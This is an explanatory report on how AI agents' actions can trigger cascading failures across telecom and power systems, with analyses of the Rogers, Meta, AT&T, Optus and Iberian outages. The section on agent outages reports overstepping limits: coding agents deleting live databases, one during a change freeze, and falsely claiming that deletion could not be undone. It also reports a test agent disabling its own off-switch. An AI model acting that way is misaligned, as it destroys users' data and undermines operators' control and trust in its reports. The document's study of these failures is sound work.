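# Predicting cascading side effects of AI actions in interdependent systems

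## What a cascading side effect is and where AI systems can cause one

A cascading side effect is unintended harm that an action causes in one system and that then spreads to others. Engineers have long studied how a storm, a broken part or a human mistake can start failures that spread through power grids and telecom networks. AI agents are a newer possible cause. These programs use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with software tools, and companies now let them change running services.

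Suppose a telecom company has an agent look after its routers. One router has begun to lose data, and the agent proposes to restart it. The restart is an *action*, meaning a change that an agent makes, or asks someone to make, in a running system. It will take four minutes, and the company's tools show that neighbouring routers can carry the traffic in the meantime. But the router also carries the only control link to an electrical substation. The grid company's control room uses that link to read the substation's meters and to open and close its switches, so it can do neither during the restart.

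Losing the link is a *side effect*, a change that an action causes but that isn't part of its goal. Most days it would have no further consequences. But if a power line near the substation overloads during those four minutes, nobody in the control room can relieve it. Protective equipment disconnects the line, its load moves to other lines, and one of those may disconnect too. A chain of failures like this, in which each failure helps cause the next, is called a *cascade*.

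The routers and the power grid are two *layers*, meaning subsystems that each have their own operators, data and limits. The substation has a *dependency* on the router, meaning that it stops working, or works worse, when the router fails. The router may in turn draw its electricity from the substation. Dependencies that run both ways between two systems are called *interdependence*, and they can carry a failure back to where it began. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (Banerjee, Das and Sen, 2017) describes this relationship in real infrastructure, where grid control systems receive their operating commands over the communication network, while routers and cell towers need the grid's power.

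A *risk checker* is any person, rule, program or model that judges an action's risk before the action happens. The telecom company's tools make a *single-layer check*, which uses the data and limits of only one layer. They approve the restart even though all their data is correct. A *joint check* models several layers and the dependencies between them, so it would include the substation's link and its lack of a second route.

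### Four kinds of dependency

In *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies* (2001), Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly sorted the ways infrastructures rely on one another into four classes. Petit and Lewis, at Argonne National Laboratory, later presented the same four (2015), and Penn State World Campus reprints the definitions for a course on the infrastructure behind health care.

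A system has a physical dependency when it needs the material output of another system. The paper's example is a railway and a coal-fired power plant, each of which supplies something the other needs to run. A system has a cyber dependency when its state depends on information sent through the information infrastructure, as when computers control power grids or direct railcars. The substation's control link is a cyber dependency, and the router's need for electricity is a physical one.

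Two systems are geographically dependent when they are close enough together that one local event can damage both. For example, an electrical line and a fibre-optic cable may hang under the same bridge. Neither affects the other in normal use, but damage to the bridge can cut both. A checker that follows only flows of power and data will miss this dependency because nothing passes between the two cables.

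The last class, logical dependency, covers every other mechanism, often human choice. For example, low petrol prices lead more people to drive on holiday, which causes congestion. In the router example, a blackout might lead thousands of people to make calls at once and overload the mobile network, even though no component in that part of the chain has failed.

### How AI safety research measured side effects

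AI safety researchers came to study side effects through their work on the rewards used to train agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A reward for one task gives an agent no incentive to avoid disturbing the rest of its environment. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but can't list everything that a robot might break.

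"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests a general penalty for changing the environment, but the penalty is hard to define. If it measures distance from the starting state, the agent has a reason to resist every change, including natural ones and those that other people make. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened had the agent stayed passive works better. The paper also considers penalising an agent's "empowerment", an information-theoretic measure of its control over its surroundings, but this measure can understate harm to infrastructure. In the paper's example, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit of empowerment because the agent can only press it or not press it.

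Two measures followed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise lost options. For every state *s* in the model, they compute how easily the agent can reach it from the present state and how easily it could have reached it from a baseline state, the one that would have resulted had the agent done nothing on its last step. The measure *R* runs from 0 (impossible) to 1. They keep the losses, ignore the gains and average:

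penalty = (1/|S|) × Σₛ max(R(baseline; *s*) − R(present; *s*), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states in the model. Breaking a hundred vases makes more states unreachable than breaking one, so it receives a larger penalty. A test that checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline gives both the same maximum penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, penalises a changed ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. For each goal *i*, Qᵢ is the best long-run reward that the agent could still collect after an action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

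penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(*s*, *a*) − Qᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

The agent subtracts a scaled and weighted version of this sum from its reward. Gains count as well as losses, partly so that the agent has no incentive to avoid being switched off. Surprisingly, as few as five random goals were enough to deter side effects that nobody had specified in small grid worlds with a few movable objects. This is apparently because the ability to reach one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to reach others.

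Both groups had difficulty with delayed effects, which matter a great deal in cascades. An agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt has broken nothing yet, but the vase may break later. In one test by Turner and colleagues, an agent that compared only the next step disabled its own off-switch because the shutdown lay further ahead. They therefore had their planning agents simulate events up to the ninth step. Krakovna and colleagues objected that a comparison at a single future moment misses whatever happens after it, so they summed the comparisons over all later steps, giving less weight to distant ones.

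Looking further ahead still doesn't help with harm outside the model. If the model includes the routers but not the substation, its state records only which routers are running and how much traffic they carry. After the restart, the agent can reach every such state and attain every goal defined on the routers as easily as before. The penalty is the same whether or not the substation lost its link, because the model represents both outcomes as the same state. Random goals succeed because goals are correlated, but that doesn't help here either, since all the goals in the experiments belonged to one environment. An agent that learned from experience might register a blackout once it reached the routers, but only after the harm had occurred.

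*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a recent extension, has the same boundary. It allows any scoring function in place of the Q-values and adjusts the weight of the penalty during operation, which yields a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The guarantee can cover only outcomes that somebody records as undesirable, and a telecom company may never hear of a near miss at a substation. Amodei and colleagues had already observed that side effects are a proxy for negative externalities, the economic term for harm to other parties. In infrastructure, those parties usually keep their own records and run their own models.

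### What agents do in infrastructure now

The use of AI agents is furthest along in cloud computing. Agents for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running, are in commercial use. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) describes them helping smaller teams find root causes and apply patches faster. After an email outage of about a day in November 2026, Microsoft plans to deploy more agents to help its engineers diagnose failures and sift data, according to *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026). An agent that only diagnoses can mislead an engineer, but it cannot take a service offline itself. Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, can go beyond diagnosis and act on a user's behalf. Amazon has an internal target of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused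 by Amazon's own AI tools*.

Most published work on agents for power grids describes research prototypes. GridMind, which Jin, Kim and Kwon (2025) call an early prototype, lets an engineer ask questions about a grid model in ordinary language. The language model plans the analysis and calls conventional solvers for every number. GridMind can also test the grid against the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any one major element. Jin, Kim and Kwon ran it on standard test networks of 14 to 300 nodes, and every language model they tried solved the 118-node case each time.

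In *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, Rojas, Albassam and colleagues (2026) built an agent that proposes fixes when the loss of a component pushes a power grid outside its operating limits. It repaired 17 of 39 such cases and cut total violations by 52.3 percent. They require the system to report only numbers that a trusted solver has produced and a separate check has passed. They also review other prototypes that test a fix in a sandbox before applying it.

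These checks are serious, but they cover only the power system, which GridMind models as nodes, generators, lines and transformers. If disconnecting a line left a telecom exchange on battery power, the solver could correctly report that the grid was within its limits, but the report would not include the effect on the exchange.

### Outages in which an agent took the harmful action

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. The agent's answers also included the false claim that the deletion could not be rolled back, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Most of the account comes from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. Replit then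 began automatically separating development databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Amazon disputes press reports of the second case. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that Amazon engineers had let Kiro make changes in December 2025 and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". According to Engadget's account of the report, a 13-hour interruption followed, mainly in China. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the event affected one service, a tool for viewing cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It has since required peer review for access to live systems. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting its cloud "entirely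 false", though The Decoder quotes an earlier statement that a second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

The two accounts of the December incident are closer than their tone suggests. Amazon accepted that AI tools were involved but called this a coincidence. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and an agent used them. Whether this was a human or an AI failure matters more for blame than for prevention, since a checker between the agent and the live system could have caught the deletion either way.

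On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy kept for tests. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that a single command did the damage, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The agent's access token for the test environment also worked in the live one, and the cloud provider, Railway, did not ask for confirmation. The backups were on the same storage volume as the data, so one deletion destroyed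 both.

The Replit deletion stayed within one application's data, and according to Amazon, the December interruption stayed within one service. The PocketOS failure is harder to classify because, strictly speaking, it did cross layers. Storage run by one company failed and took down another company's application, which rental firms relied on. But every application depends on its database, so this dependency was obvious without mapping the system. None of the three failures spread from one kind of infrastructure to another, such as from telecoms to power.

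Ordinary software bugs and changes made by people have done wider damage than AI systems. A bug in ordinary automation software interrupted Amazon's cloud for 15 hours in October 2025 and disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, among others. A change made by human engineers caused the 2022 Rogers outage in Canada. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) names software bugs, hardware limits and cooling as the main causes of that year's largest cloud failures, but *Old infrastructure, AI-driven fixes behind wave of US outages* (AFP, 2026) says AI contributed to the failures in November 2026.

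Tighter permissions would probably have stopped all three agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents overstep. It tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and in 15.2 percent of runs the agent changed something the user had not authorised. The rate was 9.4 percent when the item to be changed stood alone, 22.1 percent when it belonged to a linked structure such as a recurring series, and 21.0 percent when related items were in other tools. The paper reports an association and does not claim a cause, but the result suggests that connected systems give an agent more ways to go wrong.

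The router restart would pass such a test, because the company authorised it and the agent changed nothing else. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) comes closer to testing for this problem. In its sequences of steps, the last action looks harmless alone, and the risk becomes apparent only once a checker reconstructs the state of the system around it. The cases were written to have that property, so they can't show how often it occurs in practice. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, argue that robustness within single layers is no longer sufficient for agentic systems. They offer reasoning but no measurements, and the layers they discuss are mostly those of an AI system itself, from hardware up to the agent.

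Joint checks also have drawbacks. A telecom company would need records that a grid company may be unwilling to share, and someone would have to keep the combined model up to date. Most router restarts disturb nobody outside the network, which raises the question of when checking one layer is enough.

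## Telecom failures that passed a risk check

Before changing their networks, telecom companies already rate each change for risk, have colleagues review it and test the riskier ones in a laboratory. Between 2021 and 2025, changes that passed such checks caused major outages at Rogers in Canada, Meta and AT&T in the United States, and Optus in Australia. None of the published accounts lists an AI agent as a cause. But a company that lets an agent propose changes would probably put them through the same checks, so it matters how those checks failed and whether a joint check would have done better.

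### Rogers, July 2022

Rogers runs mobile and fixed-line networks across Canada. In 2022 both networks sent their traffic through one set of central routers, called the core. Distribution routers sat between the core and the equipment that connects customers. The fullest public account of that year's failure is Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), written for the Canadian telecom regulator. Many passages in the published version are blacked out, but the main steps of the failure are clear.

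Rogers was upgrading its core network in seven phases. It rated the first change as high risk and later ones as medium. By the sixth phase the rating had fallen to low, because the company's risk algorithm lowered the rating after earlier phases caused no trouble. A low-risk change needed no extra scrutiny, higher-level approval or laboratory test.

At 4:43 a.m. Eastern time on 8 July, Rogers staff cleaning up a distribution router's configuration files deleted a filter. The distribution routers held routes to the whole internet. Networks exchange these routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), but Rogers used another protocol, Open Shortest Path First (OSPF), inside its own network. The filter controlled which BGP routes passed into OSPF. Without it, the routers' default settings let all of them through.

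By 4:58 a.m. the flood of routes had exceeded the memory of every core router, and the routers stopped processing traffic. Operators can limit how much routing data a router accepts, but Rogers had not done so on its core routers. More than 12 million customers lost service. Rogers restored service gradually until 7:00 a.m. the next day, about 26 hours after the core failed.

The harm went well beyond phones and home internet because Rogers's customers included hospitals, utilities, transport services and Interac, which handles electronic payments. Many people could not reach 911 because of a problem between layers of the network. Rogers's radio network was still running even though the core behind it had failed, so many phones stayed attached to Rogers instead of switching to another company's network for emergency calls.

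Engineers could not simply put the filter back, because they normally reached the routers through a management network (a network for controlling and repairing equipment) that ran over the failed core. The operations centre had no backup connection from another company. Staff phones also relied on Rogers, so the company had to send out SIM cards from rival operators, and nearly five hours passed before it dispatched them to remote sites. Rogers told emergency call providers about the outage almost four hours after the filter was deleted.

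Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause. Its staff could not read the failed routers' error logs at first. Rogers had also made several changes that night, so it was hard to tell which one to undo. Technicians focused on the core routers before looking at the distribution routers.

### What a joint check would have caught at Rogers

The risk score was a poor guide even for a single-layer check. If every phase had the same chance *p* of causing an outage, the chance of five successes in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁵, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 0.45. Five successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly half at the 95 percent confidence level. The calculation also favors Rogers, because it assumes that the phases were alike. According to Xona Partners, industry practice treats a change to how routes pass from BGP into OSPF as high risk and calls for a laboratory test first.

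Adding data from other layers would not have fixed this score, since the algorithm could still have lowered the total because of past success. Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. Xona Partners found that the new one would have classed the deletion as restricted and rated it high risk. That result is encouraging, but it comes from one case whose answer the designers already knew, and Xona Partners cautioned that only use would show how well the algorithm works.

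A laboratory test could have revealed the crash if the lab had core routers like the real ones and a realistic number of routes. This would not have required a joint check either, because the distribution and core routers belonged to the same company and the same layer, internet routing. Rogers had the means to test how one affected the other but skipped the test because the risk score was low.

The core routers had no overload limit. With one, the same mistake would have done far less damage. A checker that read the routers' settings could have detected this weakness, again using data from only one layer.

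A joint check would have helped by listing everything that relied on the shared core, including mobile service, home internet, emergency calls and payments. The list would not have predicted that deleting a filter could crash the core, but it would have shown how much would fail if the core crashed. Xona Partners did not consider the shared core a design flaw, because many large operators make the same trade between cost and performance. Rogers still decided to build a separate core for its mobile network, at a planned cost of $261 million.

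A joint check would also have found the problem with the recovery tools. The management network needed the core to run, and engineers needed the management network to repair the core. This interdependence helped turn a mistake made in minutes into an outage of more than a day. Judging by the report, a joint check might not have prevented the Rogers failure, but it would have given a much better idea of how far the failure could spread and how long it could last, which alone was reason enough to test the change first.

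### Meta, October 2021

Facebook, now Meta, had a tool to stop dangerous commands. The tool failed on 4 October 2021, and the company's apps went offline worldwide for more than seven hours, according to ThousandEyes, which monitors internet performance.

Facebook (2021) described the failure the next day. A *backbone* of routers and tens of thousands of miles of fibre-optic cable links its data centres. During routine maintenance, somebody issued a command to assess the backbone's available capacity, but the command took down every connection in the backbone. An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed to because of a bug. When Communications of the ACM asked for more detail, the company referred it to the published account, which does not identify the command or the bug.

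An automatic safety rule then made things worse. Facebook's name servers, which translate web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use, ran in smaller facilities around the world and announced their location to the rest of the internet through BGP. If a name server could not reach the data centres, the rule treated this as a sign that the server's own network connection was faulty and withdrew its announcement.

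This rule is sensible when one site has a problem, because users can go to another. On 4 October every site lost contact with the data centres at once, so they all withdrew. The name servers were still working, but nobody outside could find them. Someone who checked the rule at a single site would have found nothing wrong with it. The danger was that all the sites depended on one backbone, and a joint check should include shared dependencies like this.

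The loss of the name servers also broke many of the internal tools engineers used to investigate outages. Their normal access to the data centres was down, and so was the separate "out-of-band" access they kept for emergencies. Facebook sent engineers to the buildings, where strict physical security slowed them down. Once inside, they found the routers hard to modify because the company had designed them to resist tampering.

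By then the failure had also cut power use at individual data centres by tens of megawatts. A sudden return to full load could have endangered anything from electrical systems to caches, which store frequently used data. Facebook brought its services back slowly and avoided a second failure.

A joint check probably would not have prevented the outage by itself. The audit tool appears to have been built for the right purpose, but a bug kept it from blocking the command, and such a bug would also defeat a wider check. A second barrier that did not share the tool's code might have stopped the command. A joint check made earlier, when the company was designing the name servers and the emergency access, could have shown that both might fail along with the backbone.

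### AT&T, February 2024

A protective mechanism at AT&T cut off every customer. The US telecom regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), traced the outage to one new piece of equipment in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (2024).

At 2:42 a.m. Central time, an employee added the equipment, which was misconfigured, to the live network to expand capacity. AT&T's procedures required a colleague to review the configuration, but nobody did, and laboratory testing had not revealed the error. The FCC concluded that the tests either did not replicate the live network or did not cover the effect of such a mistake on the wider network. Other equipment passed the error on. Three minutes after the change, the network entered "protect mode", which was meant to stop the problem from spreading, and disconnected all devices.

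The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million voice calls. More than 25,000 calls to emergency centres failed. As at Rogers, a caller's chances of reaching 911 depended on which network the phone had attached to. A phone in emergency-only mode could get through on another company's masts but not on AT&T's. The outage also cut off FirstNet, the network for US emergency workers, which AT&T restored first.

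AT&T removed the faulty equipment in about two hours, but full recovery took at least twelve because every phone tried to register with the network again at once and overloaded the registration systems. AT&T had built protect mode to contain an error that might spread, but had not prepared for what would happen when protect mode ended.

In a notice that November, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers* (2024), the regulator judged that known best practices would likely have prevented or mitigated the outage. These include testing in a laboratory that simulates the target network and its load, and checking the results after a change. All had existed for almost a decade or more. This is a fair argument for getting the basic checks working before building an elaborate joint model. It applies less well to the ten hours of congestion, because a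 reviewer who looked only at the new equipment would have had no reason to think about the registration systems.

### Recovery tools that depend on the failed system

The outages at Rogers and Meta lasted so long partly because the failures also disabled the means of repair. An ordinary risk check estimates how likely an action is to go wrong. These cases suggest also checking whether the people and tools needed to undo the action could still reach the equipment if it did. An AI agent that works over the network it is changing has the same problem, since a bad change may cut the connection the agent planned to use to reverse it.

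Restoring devices in person is slower than restoring them remotely. After an earlier Optus outage, in November 2023, staff had to reboot around 100 devices by hand at 14 locations, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage*.

Rogers has since built a separate management network with its own core, bought backup connections from other internet providers for its operations centre and other critical sites, and given more of its emergency staff SIM cards from other companies. These measures remove the dependency on the main core, although a backup line is of limited use if it shares a cable route with the line it replaces. They also cost money, and a company can have good reasons to accept a slower repair. Facebook, for example, defended the physical security that had delayed its engineers, arguing that better protection every day was worth a slower recovery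 from a rare event.

Drills had not exposed these weaknesses at either company. Rogers held drills before its outage, but they did not reveal the lack of backup phones and connections. Facebook ran "storm" exercises in which it took a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Its experience with these exercises helped it restore service safely, but it had never run one in which the entire backbone was down.

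Rogers handled one part of the recovery better than AT&T later did. After an outage in April 2021, it had learned to let phones back onto the network gradually, and it did so again in July 2022. But Xona Partners noted that Rogers had not fully extended its 2021 improvements from the mobile network, where the earlier failure happened, to the core.

### Optus, September 2025

The Optus outage of 18 September 2025 was tiny by comparison, which made it harder to notice. For almost 14 hours, about three-quarters of calls to Australia's emergency number (000) failed in the affected areas. The Department of Infrastructure's *Optus situation report* gave an early count of 624 affected calls. Newell's *Optus triple-0 failure* reports that the outage was linked to two deaths.

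Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) describes the outage, drawing on a review that Optus's board commissioned from Kerry Schott, a former telecom executive. Optus had asked its contractor, Nokia, to upgrade 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades went well. Before the sixteenth, an engineer who had doubts about the procedure isolated the firewall as a precaution. Nobody had diverted its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls.

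The written risk assessment classified the change as having "no impact", and the company's inventory listed the firewall as "low risk". Nokia had chosen a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include diverting the traffic, and three of its engineers reviewed the choice without noticing the gap. The six previous upgrades of this type of firewall had succeeded, but engineers had not isolated the equipment in any of them, so those upgrades could not have shown how isolating it would affect emergency calls.

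Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that the company's measurements had shown nothing abnormal after the upgrade and that it did not specifically monitor emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Optus firewall upgrade behind 13-hour Triple Zero outage*. The Schott review found that Optus did count emergency calls, but only as a national total, so a regional failure did not show. It also found that alerts had gone off at both Nokia and Optus during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers took theirs for a false alarm caused by the work, and Optus's engineers asked Nokia about theirs but did not investigate further. When engineers checked whether the upgrade had worked, they missed that the rate of failed calls was rising.

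Telstra, Optus's larger rival, runs the service that answers emergency calls and might have raised the alarm, but it had no useful signal either. It told a parliamentary inquiry that, by Optus's count, the outage had affected 605 phone numbers, 66 of which had connected to another network. iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports that the extra calls, spread over three regions and 14 hours, were too few to stand out. Telstra's dashboards also showed no noticeable drop in calls from Optus.

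An earlier fix may also have contributed. A timer in Optus's network controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because some Google phones could not reconnect after a failed emergency call. The review found that this setting was the only significant difference between how Optus and other Australian networks handled emergency calls, and Optus has since changed it back. Engineers can't judge such a setting by checking the network alone, because its effect depends on the software in people's phones.

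Surfing Complexity criticises the review for listing ten mistakes without asking why each decision seemed reasonable at the time. The review blamed poor adherence to procedure, yet the engineer had correctly followed a procedure that three colleagues had approved. An automated check that compared the engineer's steps with the approved procedure would have found that they matched. To catch the error, it would have needed to treat emergency calls as a separate service and confirm that they had another route.

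### The four checks compared

| Case | What the check relied on | What it left out | Where the harm appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, 2022 | A low risk score based on earlier successful phases | The flood of routes into a core with no overload limit; the services and repair tools that needed the core | Mobile, fixed-line, emergency and payment services |
| Meta, 2021 | An audit tool with a bug that kept it from blocking the command | The simultaneous withdrawal of the name servers; the loss of emergency access | The company's apps worldwide, its internal tools and its data centres' power use |
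| AT&T, 2024 | Laboratory tests that missed the error; a required review that nobody carried out | The disconnection of every device and the rush to register again | Calls and 5G data across the country, including emergency calls |
| Optus, 2025 | A "no impact" rating and a reviewed procedure | The lack of another route for emergency calls | Emergency callers in several states and territories |

### What investigated failures leave out

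All four cases come from investigations of failures. When a checker correctly stops a dangerous change, there is no outage and usually no public report. Smaller failures can also go unreported. US rules require a mobile operator to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes of calls, equivalent to 30,000 people for half an hour. Other triggers include a possible effect on an emergency call centre. The FCC presumes these reports are confidential, so most reported failures are not open to study either.

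This selection makes it impossible to calculate a *miss rate*, the share of harmful actions that a checker approves. The four outages count as misses, but nobody has published how many harmful changes the same companies' checks stopped.

The fact that two of the outages followed low risk ratings doesn't show that such ratings are worthless. Suppose an operator makes 10,000 changes in a year and rates 9,000 of them as low risk. If two changes cause outages and both had low ratings, then every outage followed a low rating, but only one in 4,500 low-rated changes caused an outage. To judge the ratings, the operator would also need to know whether the changes it rated high risk, and then stopped or corrected, would have caused outages. It could keep a record of those changes and test a sample of them in a laboratory.

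## Power grid failures that crossed layers

Power grids must meet the N-1 rule no matter how well earlier changes went, which makes it a stricter check than the risk ratings at Rogers and Optus. But grids that met the rule have still collapsed. Sometimes the failure spread through equipment that the rule's usual calculation leaves out, and sometimes operators could have stopped it with tools they already had.

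### What the N-1 rule tests

UCTE, the association that coordinated Europe's grid operators in 2003, set out the rule in its *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004). After any single incident, such as the loss of a line, operators must be able to keep the grid stable, and must then return it as soon as possible to a state in which it could survive another loss. Because operators may act after the incident, a grid can meet the rule even if losing one line would overload a neighbouring line, provided they have prepared a way to relieve the overload in time.

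Control-room software usually tests the rule on a model of the transmission network, which carries power over long distances at high voltage. It removes one element at a time and calculates the flows and voltages once the grid has settled. Albustami and Taha (2025) point out in *The Iberian Blackout* that this calculation leaves out how the voltage changes in the seconds before the grid settles, as well as the settings of overvoltage relays inside power plants. A *relay* is a device that triggers a disconnection when a measurement passes a set limit.

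Two more omissions matter for cascades. The model usually reduces each distribution network, which delivers power to homes and businesses, to a single demand for power where it joins the transmission network. The calculation also assumes that communications work, although relays need correct signals and operators need to reach one another.

The results can also be out of date. Such tools typically run every 5 or 10 minutes or when triggered, and operators can switch equipment faster than the tools update, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026).

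### Iberia, April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's briefing on the findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's worst in over 20 years and the first caused by overvoltage.

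Voltage on an alternating-current grid depends on *reactive power*, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that operators have to control reactive power locally because it doesn't travel well over long distances.

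A power line absorbs about X × I² of reactive power and produces about B × V², where I is the current, V is the voltage, and X and B are properties of the line. If the current halves, the line absorbs a quarter as much reactive power but produces about the same amount, so lightly loaded lines tend to raise the voltage.

Wind and solar plants supplied about 70 percent of Spain's generation that day. Only ten conventional power stations were available to control voltage, and few of them were in the south-west, where most of the wind and solar plants were. Spanish rules required renewable plants to run at a *fixed power factor*, so the reactive power they absorbed varied with their output rather than with the voltage. When a plant cut its output, it also absorbed less reactive power, which pushed the voltage up.

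From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Iberia oscillated at 0.63 cycles per second. Investigators traced this to the controls of a renewable plant. A slower oscillation, at 0.21 cycles per second, followed from 12:19 to 12:22, in which generators in Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe.

The Spanish and French operators responded under an agreed protocol by reducing exports from Spain to France and setting the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant flow. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish operator, reconnected ten lines. It also disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. The oscillations died away, but the voltage rose because the lines now carried less current and fewer reactors were absorbing reactive power.

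ENTSO-E considers these measures a success and notes that the voltage stayed within its operating range. But EPRI, a US research institute, estimated that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and concluded that the operators had treated the symptoms rather than the cause. Iberdrola and Endesa, which run power plants in Spain, paid for EPRI's review, so they had an interest in who was blamed. Either way, the rise in voltage was a side effect of actions meant to protect the grid.

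By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) network was below 420 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the panel's timeline of what followed.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect, for unknown reasons | 208 MW |
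| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand on the distribution networks rises | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects on overvoltage, taking several plants with it | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
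| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses | |

The changes before 12:33:19, excluding the first 500 MW, add up to about 2,535 MW. Each disconnection removed reactive power absorption as well as generation, so the voltage rose at the plants that remained connected. Albustami and Taha estimate that the first reduction in output removed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power), assuming a power factor of 0.98. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 megavars.

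The defences were too slow or designed for a different problem. At 12:32, operators had about 58 percent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected, and they had to connect the rest by hand. An automatic scheme designed for generation shortages cut off customers when the frequency fell. This reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage further, although Bialek reports that blocking the scheme would not have prevented the blackout.

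### Rooftop solar and the voltage inside plants

Spain allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, while the usual European limit was 420 kV. According to Bialek, transmission voltages in Spain stayed below 435 kV until 12:33:18, by which time the grid had lost about 2.5 gigawatts. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that the Granada transformer disconnected with 417.9 kV on its high-voltage side, which was within even the stricter European limit.

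This could happen because the relays that disconnected plants often measured the voltage somewhere else. Many renewable plants share substations that collect their power at 220 kV and pass it to the 400 kV network. EPRI found that fast changes on the 400 kV side led to overvoltage on the 220 kV side. Some owners had also set their relays to trip at a lower voltage than required, or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass.

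Small solar units were even harder to monitor. Most of those under 1 MW are on rooftops and connect to the distribution network. Transformers between the transmission and distribution networks adjust the local voltage in steps and after a delay, so a fast rise in voltage can reach homes before they respond. The inverters, which convert the panels' output for the grid, then disconnect to avoid damage.

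Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that rooftop solar systems tripped as the transmission voltage rose. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) reports that the panel found small solar units to be sensitive to high voltage even when the transmission voltage is within acceptable limits, though it could not investigate this in depth.

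A transmission operator can't distinguish lost rooftop generation from extra demand. When a house's panels disconnect, the house draws its electricity from the grid, and the operator sees only that the area is taking more power. Real demand can also rise, because some appliances use more power at a higher voltage. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* therefore leaves open whether the 317 MW came from solar units, real demand or both.

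Even if all 317 MW came from rooftops, they made up only about an eighth of the 2,535 MW. They still mattered because they came early and fed back into the transmission network. As distribution networks drew more power, some transmission lines carried less, which raised the voltage again. Anyone checking only transmission data would have missed the local overvoltage and mistaken its result for ordinary demand.

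The Iberian cascade crossed layers, since different companies run the transmission network, the distribution networks and the power plants. But the danger could still have been seen from the transmission layer. Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations had found the grid N-1 secure through the morning. EPRI found, however, that voltages at several places had already entered the emergency range and were reacting too strongly to changes in generation and to switching. The panel's simulations also showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. A better voltage check within the transmission network would have had a good chance of revealing the shortage of reactive power.

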